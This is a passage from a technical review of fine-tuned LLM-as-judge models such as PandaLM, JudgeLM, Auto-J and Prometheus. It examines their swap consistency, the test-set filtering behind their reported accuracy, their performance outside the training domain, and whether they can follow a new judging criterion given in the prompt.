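Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, also helps keep verdicts consistent. Tan and colleagues, who followed PandaLM's official code closely, ran the model with beam search, which kept the four most probable partial outputs at each step and returned the most probable complete one. Like decoding at temperature 0, beam search involves no random sampling, so repeating a prompt should almost always give the same verdict.

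When PandaLM's verdicts in the two orders conflict, Wang and colleagues record a tie, the same cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues use. Any deterministic judge passes the swap test perfectly under this rule, because exchanging the two answers only exchanges the two verdicts and leaves the final verdict unchanged. Even a judge that always picks the first answer would pass, since it would call every pair a tie. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) calls the rule a compromise that doubles the cost and "does not improve the reliability of LLM judges".

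None of the three choices teaches the model facts about medicine, law or any other field. The reasons and reference answers in the training data may carry some general knowledge, but they would do so with or without the filter. The choices seem to make PandaLM more consistent without making it better informed, though this is an inference from the design. Wang and colleagues describe the filter as a way to remove noise, and they did not train a version without it for comparison.

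Zhu and colleagues made the closest measurement, though they trained for stability in a different way. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter judge on 3,500 examples, then repeated the training with a swapped copy of each example added. Swap consistency rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4's verdicts rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

### The human test set

Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on human-written instructions from the evaluation set of Self-Instruct, an earlier project. The instructions cover nearly a hundred apps and websites, including Grammarly, Wikipedia and National Geographic. Three hired annotators independently labelled each pair of answers.

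The instructions and labels therefore come from people, but the answers come from the same five models as those in the training data. The annotators were also trained to look for the same qualities that the prompts had told GPT-3.5 to look for, including conciseness and formality. The test can show whether the preferences PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5 match those of people who apply the same criteria, but not how PandaLM judges when the criteria change.

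The original set had about 2,500 items. Wang and colleagues removed those on which the annotators disagreed significantly, which left 999. They explain that "such samples demand additional knowledge or hard-to-obtain information" and are hard for people to evaluate.

Removing the items that three trained annotators couldn't agree on is defensible if the aim is clean labels, since disputed labels are a poor standard for a model. But it takes out about 60% of the items, and according to the paper, these were the ones that required more knowledge. The remaining pairs are ones that a trained annotator with no special background can settle, so a judge that knew nothing about drug interactions would lose very little on the test.

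Annotators agreed closely on the final set, with average kappas of 0.85 to 0.88, but Wang and colleagues had filtered the items to keep agreement above 0.85. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well people agree on such comparisons in general.

Nobody has published PandaLM's accuracy on the removed items, and it would be hard to measure without reliable labels. If PandaLM did no better on them than guessing at random among first, second and tie, its accuracy over all 2,500 items would be 0.4 × 0.593 + 0.6 × 0.333, or about 44%, instead of the 59% it gets on the final set.

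Later papers have tested new judges on PandaLM's human-labelled set, so their results also don't cover the knowledge-heavy pairs that it leaves out. Zhu and colleagues reported that their largest JudgeLM model scored 75.2% on the set, well above GPT-4's 66.5%, while the seven-billion-parameter version scored 65.1%. In 2025, *Judging with Confidence* still used the set to check small judges trained on other data. All of these newer judges score higher than PandaLM-7B on this test.

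### Reading the accuracy figures

PandaLM-7B matched the human labels on 59.3% of the 999 pairs. GPT-3.5, its teacher, matched 63.0%, GPT-4 66.5% and PandaLM-70B 66.9%. PandaLM-70B's lead over GPT-4 is only four pairs, though Wang and colleagues write that it surpasses GPT-4. Li, Sun and colleagues count only 252 different instructions among the 999 pairs, so the pairs carry less information than 999 independent cases would.

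PandaLM-7B ended up with a tie on 297 pairs and the annotators called a tie on 105, so at least 192 of its 407 errors are ties on pairs where the annotators had a preference. The last column shows the range, calculated from the published counts, for how often each judge was right when it named a winner. It is a range because at most 105 of a judge's ties, and possibly none, matched the labels.

| Judge | Accuracy | Final ties | Accuracy when it named a winner |
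|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 297 | 69% to 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 318 | 77% to 92% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 330 | 84% to 99% |

PandaLM-7B named a winner more often than either of the larger models. A judge could name a winner only by giving the same verdict in both orders, so PandaLM was at least as decisive as they were under the swap rule. But GPT-4 was very probably more accurate when it named a winner. PandaLM could have matched it only if almost none of PandaLM's ties agreed with the annotators and GPT-4's ties included almost all of the annotators' 105 ties. So there was already a gap between a firm verdict and a correct one on PandaLM's own test, which used its criteria and left out the hard items.

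This matters less for ranking models than for judging single answers, because errors partly cancel over many pairs. PandaLM-7B and the annotators chose the same winner in nine of the ten match-ups between the five models. The exception was Bloom against Pythia, where the annotators' verdicts were almost even, at 47 wins to 49. A developer could have used PandaLM with some confidence to choose between two chatbots, even though its verdict on a particular answer would have been wrong about four times in ten.

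Rankings can also make a judge look better than it is. Wang and colleagues had PandaLM compare answers from the 7B versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2. PandaLM's training data included answers from LLaMA 1 and four other models, but none from LLaMA 2. It matched the human verdict on 71 of 100 pairs, but people preferred the LLaMA 2 answer in 70 of the 100, so a rule that always picked LLaMA 2 would have done almost as well.

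Two further comparisons show what the training contributed, the first with LLaMA-7B before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues scored it by taking whichever of the three verdicts it gave the highest probability, again in both orders, and it matched only 12.1% of the labels. That is far worse than guessing, probably because almost all of its results were ties. Its published scores are consistent with getting nearly all of the 105 tied pairs right and about 16 of the others. The ties may have come from choosing a tie directly or from contradictory verdicts when the answers were swapped.

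Tan and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in another untuned model, Mistral-7B. With one prompt it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments, and with another it declared 618 ties. Much of what fine-tuning gives a small model is therefore the basic ability to compare two answers and stick to a choice.

In the second comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a version of PandaLM-7B on the verdicts alone, without reasons or reference answers. It reached 47.3%, against 59.3% for the full version, and they conclude that the extra text helps the model understand the task. If so, it helps during training, because PandaLM writes its verdict before its reason and so doesn't use the written reason to decide.

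The size of the improvement is doubtful, though. The second answer won 472 of the 999 pairs, so a judge that always output "2" would score 47.25%, exactly the figure reported for the verdict-only model. That model's F1, which is also lower when a judge neglects some categories, was 0.315, and always answering "2" would give about 0.303. The verdict-only model seems to have learned little beyond favouring the second answer. The experiment shows that this training run went badly without the reasons, but it is weak evidence for how much reasons add to a judge that has learned the task.

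### PandaLM's measured swap consistency

Wang and colleagues did not report how often PandaLM contradicted itself before they applied the tie rule. If every contradiction became a tie, there were at most 297 contradictions by their counts, so PandaLM-7B was consistent on at least 70% of its own test pairs.

Other researchers have tested PandaLM. Zhu and colleagues used their own test set of about 5,000 response pairs, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. The leaderboard in GAIR-NLP's repository for *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023) reports PandaLM's results on the 1,392 pairs of the Auto-J test, and Tan and colleagues tested it on the 350 difficult pairs of JudgeBench.

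| Test | PandaLM-7B | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | Auto-J-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM test, no reference | 74.8% | 68.9% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| JudgeLM test, with reference | 55.4% | 62.9% | 82.8% | not reported |
| Auto-J test | 66.9% | 62.4% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| JudgeBench | 70.9% | not reported | 56.3% | not reported |

PandaLM is more consistent than its teacher, GPT-3.5, in the format it was trained on, as one would expect if the filter worked. But it agreed with the labels less often than GPT-3.5 did on both the JudgeLM test (68.6% against 73.8%) and the Auto-J test (39.4% against 42.7%).

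But a swap consistency of 67% or 75% is not high. On the Auto-J test, PandaLM changed its verdict on a third of the pairs when the answers switched places, while GPT-4 did so on about a seventh. Inconsistency still can't account for most of PandaLM's errors there, because the limit derived in the previous section allows a judge with a swap consistency of 66.9% to be right up to 83% of the time.

PandaLM's consistency fell by 19 points when it was given a reference answer, which should have made judging easier. It had been trained to write reference answers after its verdict and had never received one beforehand. Zhu and colleagues call this format bias. They found a smaller drop of the same kind in their own judge, from 73.5% to 67.8%, when they trained it without references and then tested it with them. PandaLM's consistency therefore depends partly on using the prompt format it was trained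 on.

The JudgeBench figure is misleading because most of PandaLM's apparent consistency comes from returning a tie in both orders. Every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, yet PandaLM returned a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. Another 62 outputs contained no usable verdict, and only 159 picked a winner. PandaLM can therefore have picked the same answer in both orders on at most 79 of the 350 pairs, or 23%.

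PandaLM is therefore highly consistent by some measures but not others. It should give the same verdict when the same input is repeated, because beam search involves no random draws, although none of these papers reports a repeat test. The tie rule guarantees that its final verdicts are consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. Before that rule is applied, its verdicts are more consistent under a swap than GPT-3.5's in the usual format, but clearly less consistent than those of GPT-4 or Auto-J on the same ordinary pairs.

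### The missing study

No single experiment appears to have shown that PandaLM is highly consistent, agrees poorly with specialists' labels, and lacks the specialists' knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on law and biology questions, but they used labels from GPT-4 and did not report swap consistency.

The closest results concern other judges. Tiwari found that two general-purpose models gave repeatable scores that were far from human scores, on questions that were not from a specialised field.

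*PANDA* (2025), which is unrelated to PandaLM, studied a more relevant task, using JudgeLM to rank replies to hate speech in Chinese. JudgeLM often scored AI-written replies above those that people had edited or preferred, even though the latter tended to address more directly what was wrong with the hateful statement. The paper suggests that JudgeLM rewards surface coherence over empathy and correction, and proposes fine-tuning on culturally relevant examples as future work. If so, the problem may be at least as much that JudgeLM applied the wrong criterion as that it lacked knowledge, but the paper includes no experiment to separate the two.

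## How fine-tuned judges score outside their training data

Four things can change between a judge's training and its use. The inputs may differ, as when a judge trained on short answers from 2023 models has to compare long answers from newer ones. The criterion may differ, as when a clinic cares about safety but the training labels favored clear answers. The task may require knowledge that the training pairs did not, such as which drugs interact. The answer format may differ, as when a developer asks a pairwise judge to score a single answer from 1 to 10. Real tasks often change several of these at once, so a judge's low score on a new test rarely shows which change caused it.

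### A limit on error in a new domain

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models became judges. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h that learns in a source domain S and then works in a target domain T. A domain is a distribution of inputs plus a rule that gives each input its correct label. A pairwise judge that never outputs a tie is a classifier with two labels, so their result covers it:

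error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

λ = min over h′ of [error_S(h′) + error_T(h′)]

In words, the judge's error rate on the new task is at most its error rate on the old task, plus a penalty for the difference in inputs, plus λ, the smallest total error that any single classifier of the same kind could have on the two tasks. The penalty ½·d(S, T) is the largest difference between the domains in how often two such classifiers disagree. (The full theorem has one more term, for estimating d from a finite sample.)

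Let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error. Then h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½·d(S, T) more often on the target than on the source. They disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½·d(S, T) gives the bound.

Suppose a copy editor labels 1,000 pairs for clarity, a doctor labels the same pairs for safety, and they choose different answers on 300 of them. The inputs are identical, so d is zero. But on each of those 300 pairs, any classifier's answer must differ from the editor's or the doctor's, so λ is at least 0.3. A judge that has learned the editor's labels perfectly has no errors on the source and a 30% error rate on the target, and training it on more of the editor's labels would not lower that rate.

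Ben-David and colleagues expected such conflicts to be small in practice. In one of their examples, a spam filter is adapted to a new user, and users mostly agree about what is spam. People who judge answers by different criteria may agree much less.

λ can also be large when no labels conflict. If no classifier of this kind can tell that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, all of them will do badly on the doctor's task. A large λ therefore doesn't show whether the problem is the criterion or missing knowledge.

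If the prompt states the criterion, the editor's and the doctor's versions of a pair become different inputs, so one model could label both correctly and λ may be small. But if the judge's training data never included a stated criterion, these inputs are unfamiliar, so d may be large.

The bound doesn't cover a change of format, because it assumes the same two labels in both domains. It is also only an upper limit, and it is too loose to predict a score for networks with billions of parameters. It is more useful for showing developers what to measure. They can estimate d without any labels, by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, but they need labels from the target task to estimate λ. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a related bound and calls the change in inputs "covariate shift" and the change in labels "posterior drift".

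### Four judges exchange test sets

Huang and colleagues ran each of four published judges on the others' test sets, adjusting the prompts slightly where the formats differed. PandaLM-7B, JudgeLM-7B and Auto-J-13B can all choose between two answers. Prometheus-13B was trained to score one answer at a time from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, so its test measures how well a judge's scores correlate with trusted scores.

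| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

PandaLM-7B trails GPT-4 by 7 points on its own test, 18 on JudgeLM's test and 17 on Auto-J's. The JudgeLM comparison favours GPT-4 because GPT-4 also labelled that test. People labelled the Auto-J test, so the 17-point gap is better evidence that PandaLM falls further behind GPT-4 outside its own domain.

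Judges trained on a test's own kind of data did not always score highest on it, though. On PandaLM's test, Auto-J scored 3 points higher than PandaLM, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM's score, although neither was trained on PandaLM's data. On JudgeLM's test, PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM. JudgeLM was trained on answers from eleven models and verdicts from GPT-4, while PandaLM was trained on answers from five models and verdicts from GPT-3.5. Broader data and a better teacher model may explain why JudgeLM's training transferred to the other's test and PandaLM's didn't, but the two judges also have different base models.

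The worst failures came from changes of format. When Prometheus had to compare two answers in one prompt, it matched 24.6% of the labels in JudgeLM's test, which is worse than guessing at random among first, second and tie. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2% on that test and from 16.2% to 47.8% on Auto-J's, where it beat both PandaLM and JudgeLM. Prometheus could tell better answers from worse ones to some extent, but not when both were in the same prompt.

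All four judges were also tested on MT-Bench, using conversations in which the user asks a follow-up question. The judges had been trained only on single questions. PandaLM matched 55.2% of the labels, and GPT-4 matched 66.9%. PandaLM was the most accurate of the four fine-tuned judges, even though its training data was among the narrowest. Its gap to GPT-4 was also smaller here than on the JudgeLM and Auto-J tests, so this result only weakly supports the idea that single-question training was the main problem.

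### Wrong answers that look better

LLMBar is a harder test of what a judge has learned. One of its five sets, Natural, contains ordinary pairs. The other four are adversarial, meaning that the incorrect answer looks better on the surface. In the Neighbor set, for instance, the wrong answer is a good reply to a similar but different instruction. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| LLMBar set | PandaLM-7B | DeBERTa classifier | GPT-4 |
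|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 59.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 16.5% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 21.7% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 42.6% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 26.1% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

JudgeLM and Auto-J did about as badly as PandaLM on the adversarial sets, scoring between 21% and 47%. Huang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned judges as worse than random guessing and conclude that these judges are severely biased toward superficial quality.

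That conclusion is probably right, but PandaLM's figures may exaggerate the bias. Every LLMBar pair has a correct answer, yet PandaLM can output a tie, as it usually did on JudgeBench. Huang and colleagues don't report how many ties it gave on LLMBar. If ties count as errors, a judge that guessed at random among three verdicts would score 33%, not 50%. PandaLM scores below 33% on three of the adversarial sets and above it on GPTOut. Where its accuracy is 16.5%, it may have called some of the other 83.5% of pairs ties rather than preferring the wrong answer. Still, ties alone would explain the fall from 59.0% only if they were far more common on the adversarial pairs.

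These results also lack a comparison with the judges' base models. Small models can fail on LLMBar even when they haven't been trained as judges, as Yang and colleagues found with Qwen3-1.7B. PandaLM may have learned to prefer polished answers from GPT-3.5's verdicts, or its base model may already have preferred them.

The DeBERTa column gives scores for a much smaller model that Huang and colleagues trained only to pick a label. It did better than PandaLM on every set. They suggest that training a model to generate fluent, wordy text also makes it favor such text when judging. However, they don't state which training data this DeBERTa used, and it still scored below 50% on three of the four adversarial sets.

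### Whether fine-tuned judges are only classifiers

Huang and colleagues conclude from these results, and from tests of changed criteria and prompts, that fine-tuning reduces a language model to a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted its training data. To support this, they trained three new models on each of the four judges' training sets. The first was Vicuna-7B, a chat model, which learned to write its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new output layer that could only produce a label or a score. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, which is about twenty times smaller and does not generate text.

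After training on PandaLM's data, the three models scored 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's test, all slightly above the published PandaLM-7B. On JudgeLM's test they were within about a point of one another. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, where it scored 31.7% against 47.6% for the text-generating Vicuna. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to DeBERTa's 512-token limit. The ability to generate text seems to have helped little on most of these tests.

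The three models agreed more with one another than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, they had an F1 of 83 to 85 against each other and 64 to 65 against GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

This is good evidence that the training labels matter more than the architecture, but it doesn't prove overfitting. An overfitted model normally does worse on fresh examples of the same kind than on its training examples, but these judges do well on fresh ones. Any claim of overfitting must therefore mean that they learned a rule that works only on that kind of example, which in-domain scores can't establish. DeBERTa, a small classifier, passes most of these tests. A larger judge with the same score may rely on the same cues or on better ones.

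The high agreement between the models is also partly inevitable, because two judges that each match 82% of the labels must agree on at least 64% of the pairs. But the models made many of the same mistakes on JudgeLM's test, where their F1 was lower against the labels (68 to 72) than against each other.

Either a shared shortcut or noisy labels would produce shared mistakes. Models that learn the real pattern in noisy data will agree with one another and disagree with the incorrect labels. The labels here do seem to contain a lot of noise, because GPT-4's F1 was only 73 against labels that an earlier version of GPT-4 had written.

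Huang and colleagues also argue that the judges have lost their general ability to follow instructions. They asked PandaLM and JudgeLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both kept to their original output format. However, PandaLM's base model, LLaMA-7B, may never have had this ability. It is not a chat model, and Wang and colleagues found that it struggled to follow format instructions before fine-tuning. The argument is stronger for JudgeLM, because Zhu and colleagues built it from Vicuna, which could already follow instructions.

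Another test in the same study put worked examples in the prompt. JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test set fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's own accuracy stayed at 69.0%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this kind of prompt can lower accuracy even in a model that wasn't fine-tuned as a judge.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares fine-tuned judges that score answers in several languages with their base models, using both in-domain data and FLASK, a benchmark from outside the training domain. Fine-tuning improved smaller models on both. Models with 70 billion parameters improved in-domain but got worse on FLASK, possibly because fine-tuning made them overconfident. The paper warns that in-domain gains do not transfer reliably.

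If the same holds for pairwise judges, fine-tuning probably didn't damage PandaLM-7B's general judging ability, since its base model had little to lose. Its low scores outside its training data would then come from a weak base model and training that covered too little. Huang and colleagues made the overfitting argument about small judges, but it fits large ones better.

### Two scores for PandaLM on its own test

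Wang and colleagues reported that PandaLM-7B matched 59.3% of the labels on its test set. Huang and colleagues reported 69.0% for the same public model and test set.

The most likely reason is that the two papers handled answer order differently. Wang and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted, but Huang and colleagues don't describe swapping the answers. If Huang and colleagues ran each pair only once, PandaLM's verdict would stand even on pairs where reversing the order would have changed it, and that verdict would often be right.

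The counts fit this explanation well. Under the two-order rule, PandaLM had at least 192 ties on pairs where the annotators had chosen a winner. If all 192 came from contradictions, a single run would get about half of them, or 96 pairs, right. The difference between the two scores is 97 pairs (592 correct against 689). This estimate is rough, because PandaLM may have chosen some of those ties outright, and a single run would also misjudge some pairs that the two-order rule correctly scored as ties.

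GPT-3.5 fits less well, because its score rose only from 63.0% to 64.4% even though it had 318 ties under the two-order rule. A different prompt or version of GPT-3.5 could explain the small increase, whereas PandaLM's published weights don't change.

Both scores are correct, but PandaLM's 69.0% is not comparable with another judge's score under the two-order rule. The gap between PandaLM and GPT-4 is nearly the same under both protocols, at 7.2 points in Wang and colleagues' results and 6.8 in Huang and colleagues'.

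### PandaLM against the longest answer

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested PandaLM on LMSys data, which is much closer to ordinary use. The data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or a tie. Salinas and colleagues kept specific, demanding questions and tested the judges on 3,000 of them.

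They also searched for good judges among models with no special training. They tried 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and output format, and picked a small judge (under 10 billion parameters), a medium one and a large one. The table gives the share of human verdicts that each judge matched.

| Judge | LMSys | PandaLM test |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Longest answer | 0.42 | 0.60 |
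| PandaLM-7B | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.42 | not reported |
| PandaLM-70B | not reported | 0.67 |
| Prompted small model | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Prompted medium model | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Prompted large model | 0.49 | 0.76 |

On LMSys, PandaLM-7B did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer, and JudgeLM-7B only matched it. The standard errors are about 0.01, so PandaLM's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance. All the scores are low, partly because people disagree about which answer is better and partly because a judge has to predict ties as well as winners. The best judge that Salinas and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini with a published prompt, scored only 0.50.

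The longest-answer rule did much better on PandaLM's own test, scoring 60%. PandaLM-7B scored about the same under the two-order rule, at 59.3%, but reached 69.0% in the results of Huang and colleagues. A judge could therefore get most of PandaLM's score on that test by always picking the longer answer. This doesn't show that PandaLM uses length, and its lower score on LMSys suggests that it doesn't simply pick the longer answer.

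The 0.62 for PandaLM-7B in the table is a third figure for the same judge, and it may be a copying error. Wang and colleagues report 0.619 for a different version, a 70B model trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute. The other figures Salinas and colleagues list for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PandaLM-70B all match Wang and colleagues' results.

Salinas and colleagues write that their small judge outperforms PandaLM-70B on PandaLM's test, but both score 0.67 in their results. A tie is still remarkable for a model with less than a seventh of the parameters and no training as a judge. However, they did use human votes on up to 3,548 other LMSys questions to help choose its settings, which also gave it an advantage on LMSys that PandaLM and JudgeLM didn't have.

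Salinas and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned judges' poor results to LMSys questions being longer and more complex than the training data. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues cut PandaLM's training inputs off at 1,024 tokens. But the age of the base models is an equally good explanation. PandaLM-7B is based on the original LLaMA, released in early 2023, while the small judge comes from a pool of 2024 models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). Salinas and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, without fine-tuning them as judges, using a default prompt on a random LMSys sample. The 1.5B model scored 0.37 and the 7B model 0.45. PandaLM-7B was about as accurate as the newer 1.5B model, which is one fifth of its size, although the two were tested on different samples of questions.

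All the comparison models in these studies are now outdated. Huang and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that Salinas and colleagues prompted are several generations old, as is GPT-4o mini. The gap between PandaLM-7B and the best general judges is almost certainly larger today. A judge fine-tuned now would start from a much better base model, so PandaLM's scores are weak evidence of how well it would do.

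### Changing only the answers or only the questions

New tests usually differ from the training data in many ways, but in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately varied the two parts of a judge's input, the question and the pair of answers to it. The criterion was always correctness, which they could check because the questions came from two datasets with known solutions: DeepScaleR, which has olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 fields.

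They sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weak group and a strong group. On DeepScaleR, the weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model. They fine-tuned three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods. Their measure of how well a judge copes with newer models was

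FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

where J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' answers and the subscript on Acc gives the kind of answers in the test. For judges trained on DeepScaleR, it was negative for every model and method. A negative value alone might only mean that strong models make subtler mistakes. But judges retrained on strong models' answers did better on those same tests, so the old training data was part of the problem.

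Judges trained on strong models' answers lost little performance when they judged weak models' answers, and some did better than judges trained on the weak answers. Going from weak answers in training to strong ones in use was harder. Any current use of PandaLM involves this harder change, because it was trained on answers from five early-2023 models and would now be judging answers from stronger ones.

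Singh and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy on new answers to training questions with their accuracy on questions they had never seen. Every judge was less accurate on the unseen questions, although the criterion and the models that wrote the answers were the same. One possible reason is that a judge has memorized solutions to the training questions and uses them to check new answers. If so, part of its accuracy comes from knowledge of particular questions, which doesn't help it judge answers to new ones.

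### JudgeLM on replies to hate speech

Nobody trained JudgeLM to judge replies to hate speech, yet researchers have used it for this task with apparently opposite results.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, found that JudgeLM ranked sources of counter-narratives much as human annotators did. A counter-narrative is a reply that argues against a hateful statement. They collected English replies to 20 such statements from nine sources: four language models, each with and without fine-tuning for the task, and a reference set that experts had written or edited. They compared every pair of sources on every statement, which gave 720 comparisons. Three annotators chose the more effective reply, and JudgeLM judged the same pairs. JudgeLM's ranking of the nine sources had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with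 the human ranking, while the best of the older automatic metrics reached 0.50.

The reported Spearman correlation of 0.88 appears to be wrong. The paper's comparison of the two rankings puts the reference replies third in JudgeLM's list, but their score of 8.98 is only the sixth highest. The score itself looks right, since the nine scores add up to 100 and reproduce the paper's Pearson correlation of 0.73. With the reference replies in sixth place, the Spearman correlation is 0.70. Because there are only nine sources, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

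Most of the disagreement comes from two sources of replies. People ranked the expert replies second, and JudgeLM ranked them sixth. Zubiaga and colleagues found that JudgeLM gave higher scores to longer, more detailed replies and couldn't tell true claims from false ones, while the annotators preferred short, direct replies and could penalise falsehoods. JudgeLM also ranked an untuned Llama 2 chat model fourth, when people ranked it eighth. That model often apologised and declined to answer, and JudgeLM seemed to score such refusals highly. Without the expert replies, the correlation for the eight machine sources is 0.86, so JudgeLM was a fairly good guide to which model people preferred.

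In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) used JudgeLM, Prometheus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate counter-arguments on general topics. They report that model judges' ratings correlate better with human ratings than the older metrics do. This is a low standard, because those metrics did poorly on hate speech.

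In the Chinese project *PANDA*, JudgeLM probably preferred machine-written replies because of the project's design. The researchers generated replies with a search procedure that repeatedly produced variations and favoured those with high JudgeLM scores. An annotator picked the best of the four highest-scoring replies to each statement and could edit it. JudgeLM then ranked the annotator's version against the machine replies. Since the search had already selected replies for their JudgeLM scores, most edits would probably lower the score, even if they improved the reply.

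The statistical test was also demanding. It checked whether the average rank of the human-preferred replies was worse than 1.5, where 1 is first place. A judge that ranked four replies at random would give them an average rank of 2.5 and easily fail. The 785 items therefore show that JudgeLM's top-ranked reply was often not the one the annotator preferred, but they don't show that JudgeLM systematically ranks replies people dislike above those they like.

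The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, JudgeLM undervalued replies that people had written, edited or chosen. Zubiaga and colleagues averaged over many comparisons to rank whole systems, so errors on single replies could cancel out, and none of their systems had been optimised to score well with JudgeLM. *PANDA* looked at single replies after a search for high scores, which tends to find replies that the judge overrates. In one of the project's examples, a hateful statement attacked a Russian woman who taught English in China. JudgeLM ranked a machine reply that retold her story in flattering terms above a human reply that challenged the reasoning behind the attack.

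## Whether fine-tuned judges follow a new criterion

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for a single task. If they are right, a clinic whose judge model rewards clear prose could not make it favor safer answers by adding that criterion to the prompt. If prompting did work, one judge could apply a different criterion to each task, and the criterion behind its training labels would matter much less.

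### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

The cleanest test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the criterion in the prompt. Researchers take answers labeled under two criteria, run the judge once with each criterion, and check whether its verdicts move toward the labels for the new criterion. In the warfarin example, a judge that follows its instructions should pick answer A for clarity and answer B for safety.

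The number of verdicts a judge changes does not show whether it follows a new criterion. Suppose the old and new criteria give different labels on 300 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge matches every old label. If its verdicts stay the same under the new criterion, it is right on 700 pairs. If it instead changes the right number of verdicts, 300, but picks them at random, about 90 of the changes correct a verdict and 210 spoil one, so it is right on only about 580 pairs.

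A judge can also react to wording instead of meaning. The four safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) responded about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a safety policy as to real changes in it. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of scoring rubrics without changing what each level meant, then converted the scores back. The renumbering affected every judge's scores at least somewhat, even after accounting for normal variation between repeats. A test of a new criterion therefore needs a control in which only the wording of the old criterion changes.

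A judge's consistency may also need to be measured again for each new criterion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had general judges assess the same answers in six languages. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.97 when it judged whether an answer explained its decision, but 0.58 for whether the answer was safe.

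### Factuality, toxicity and safety

Huang and colleagues gave the four fine-tuned judges tasks with narrower criteria than overall quality. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot factual errors in summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. ToxicChat tests whether it can spot toxic text, and SALAD-Bench tests whether it can pick the safer of two answers. The researchers changed each judge's usual prompt only as much as needed to state the criterion.

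Huang and colleagues tested PandaLM and JudgeLM only on SALAD-Bench, because the other datasets require a yes-or-no verdict on a single text. They had Auto-J and Prometheus score those texts and searched for the cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Judge | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | HaluEval dialogue | ToxicChat | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
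| PandaLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 57.0 |
| JudgeLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 82.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| Auto-J-13B, criterion left out | 59.6 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 87.7 | 71.8 |
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 77.1 | – |
| Prometheus-7B, criterion left out | 48.9 | 46.6 | 53.4 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

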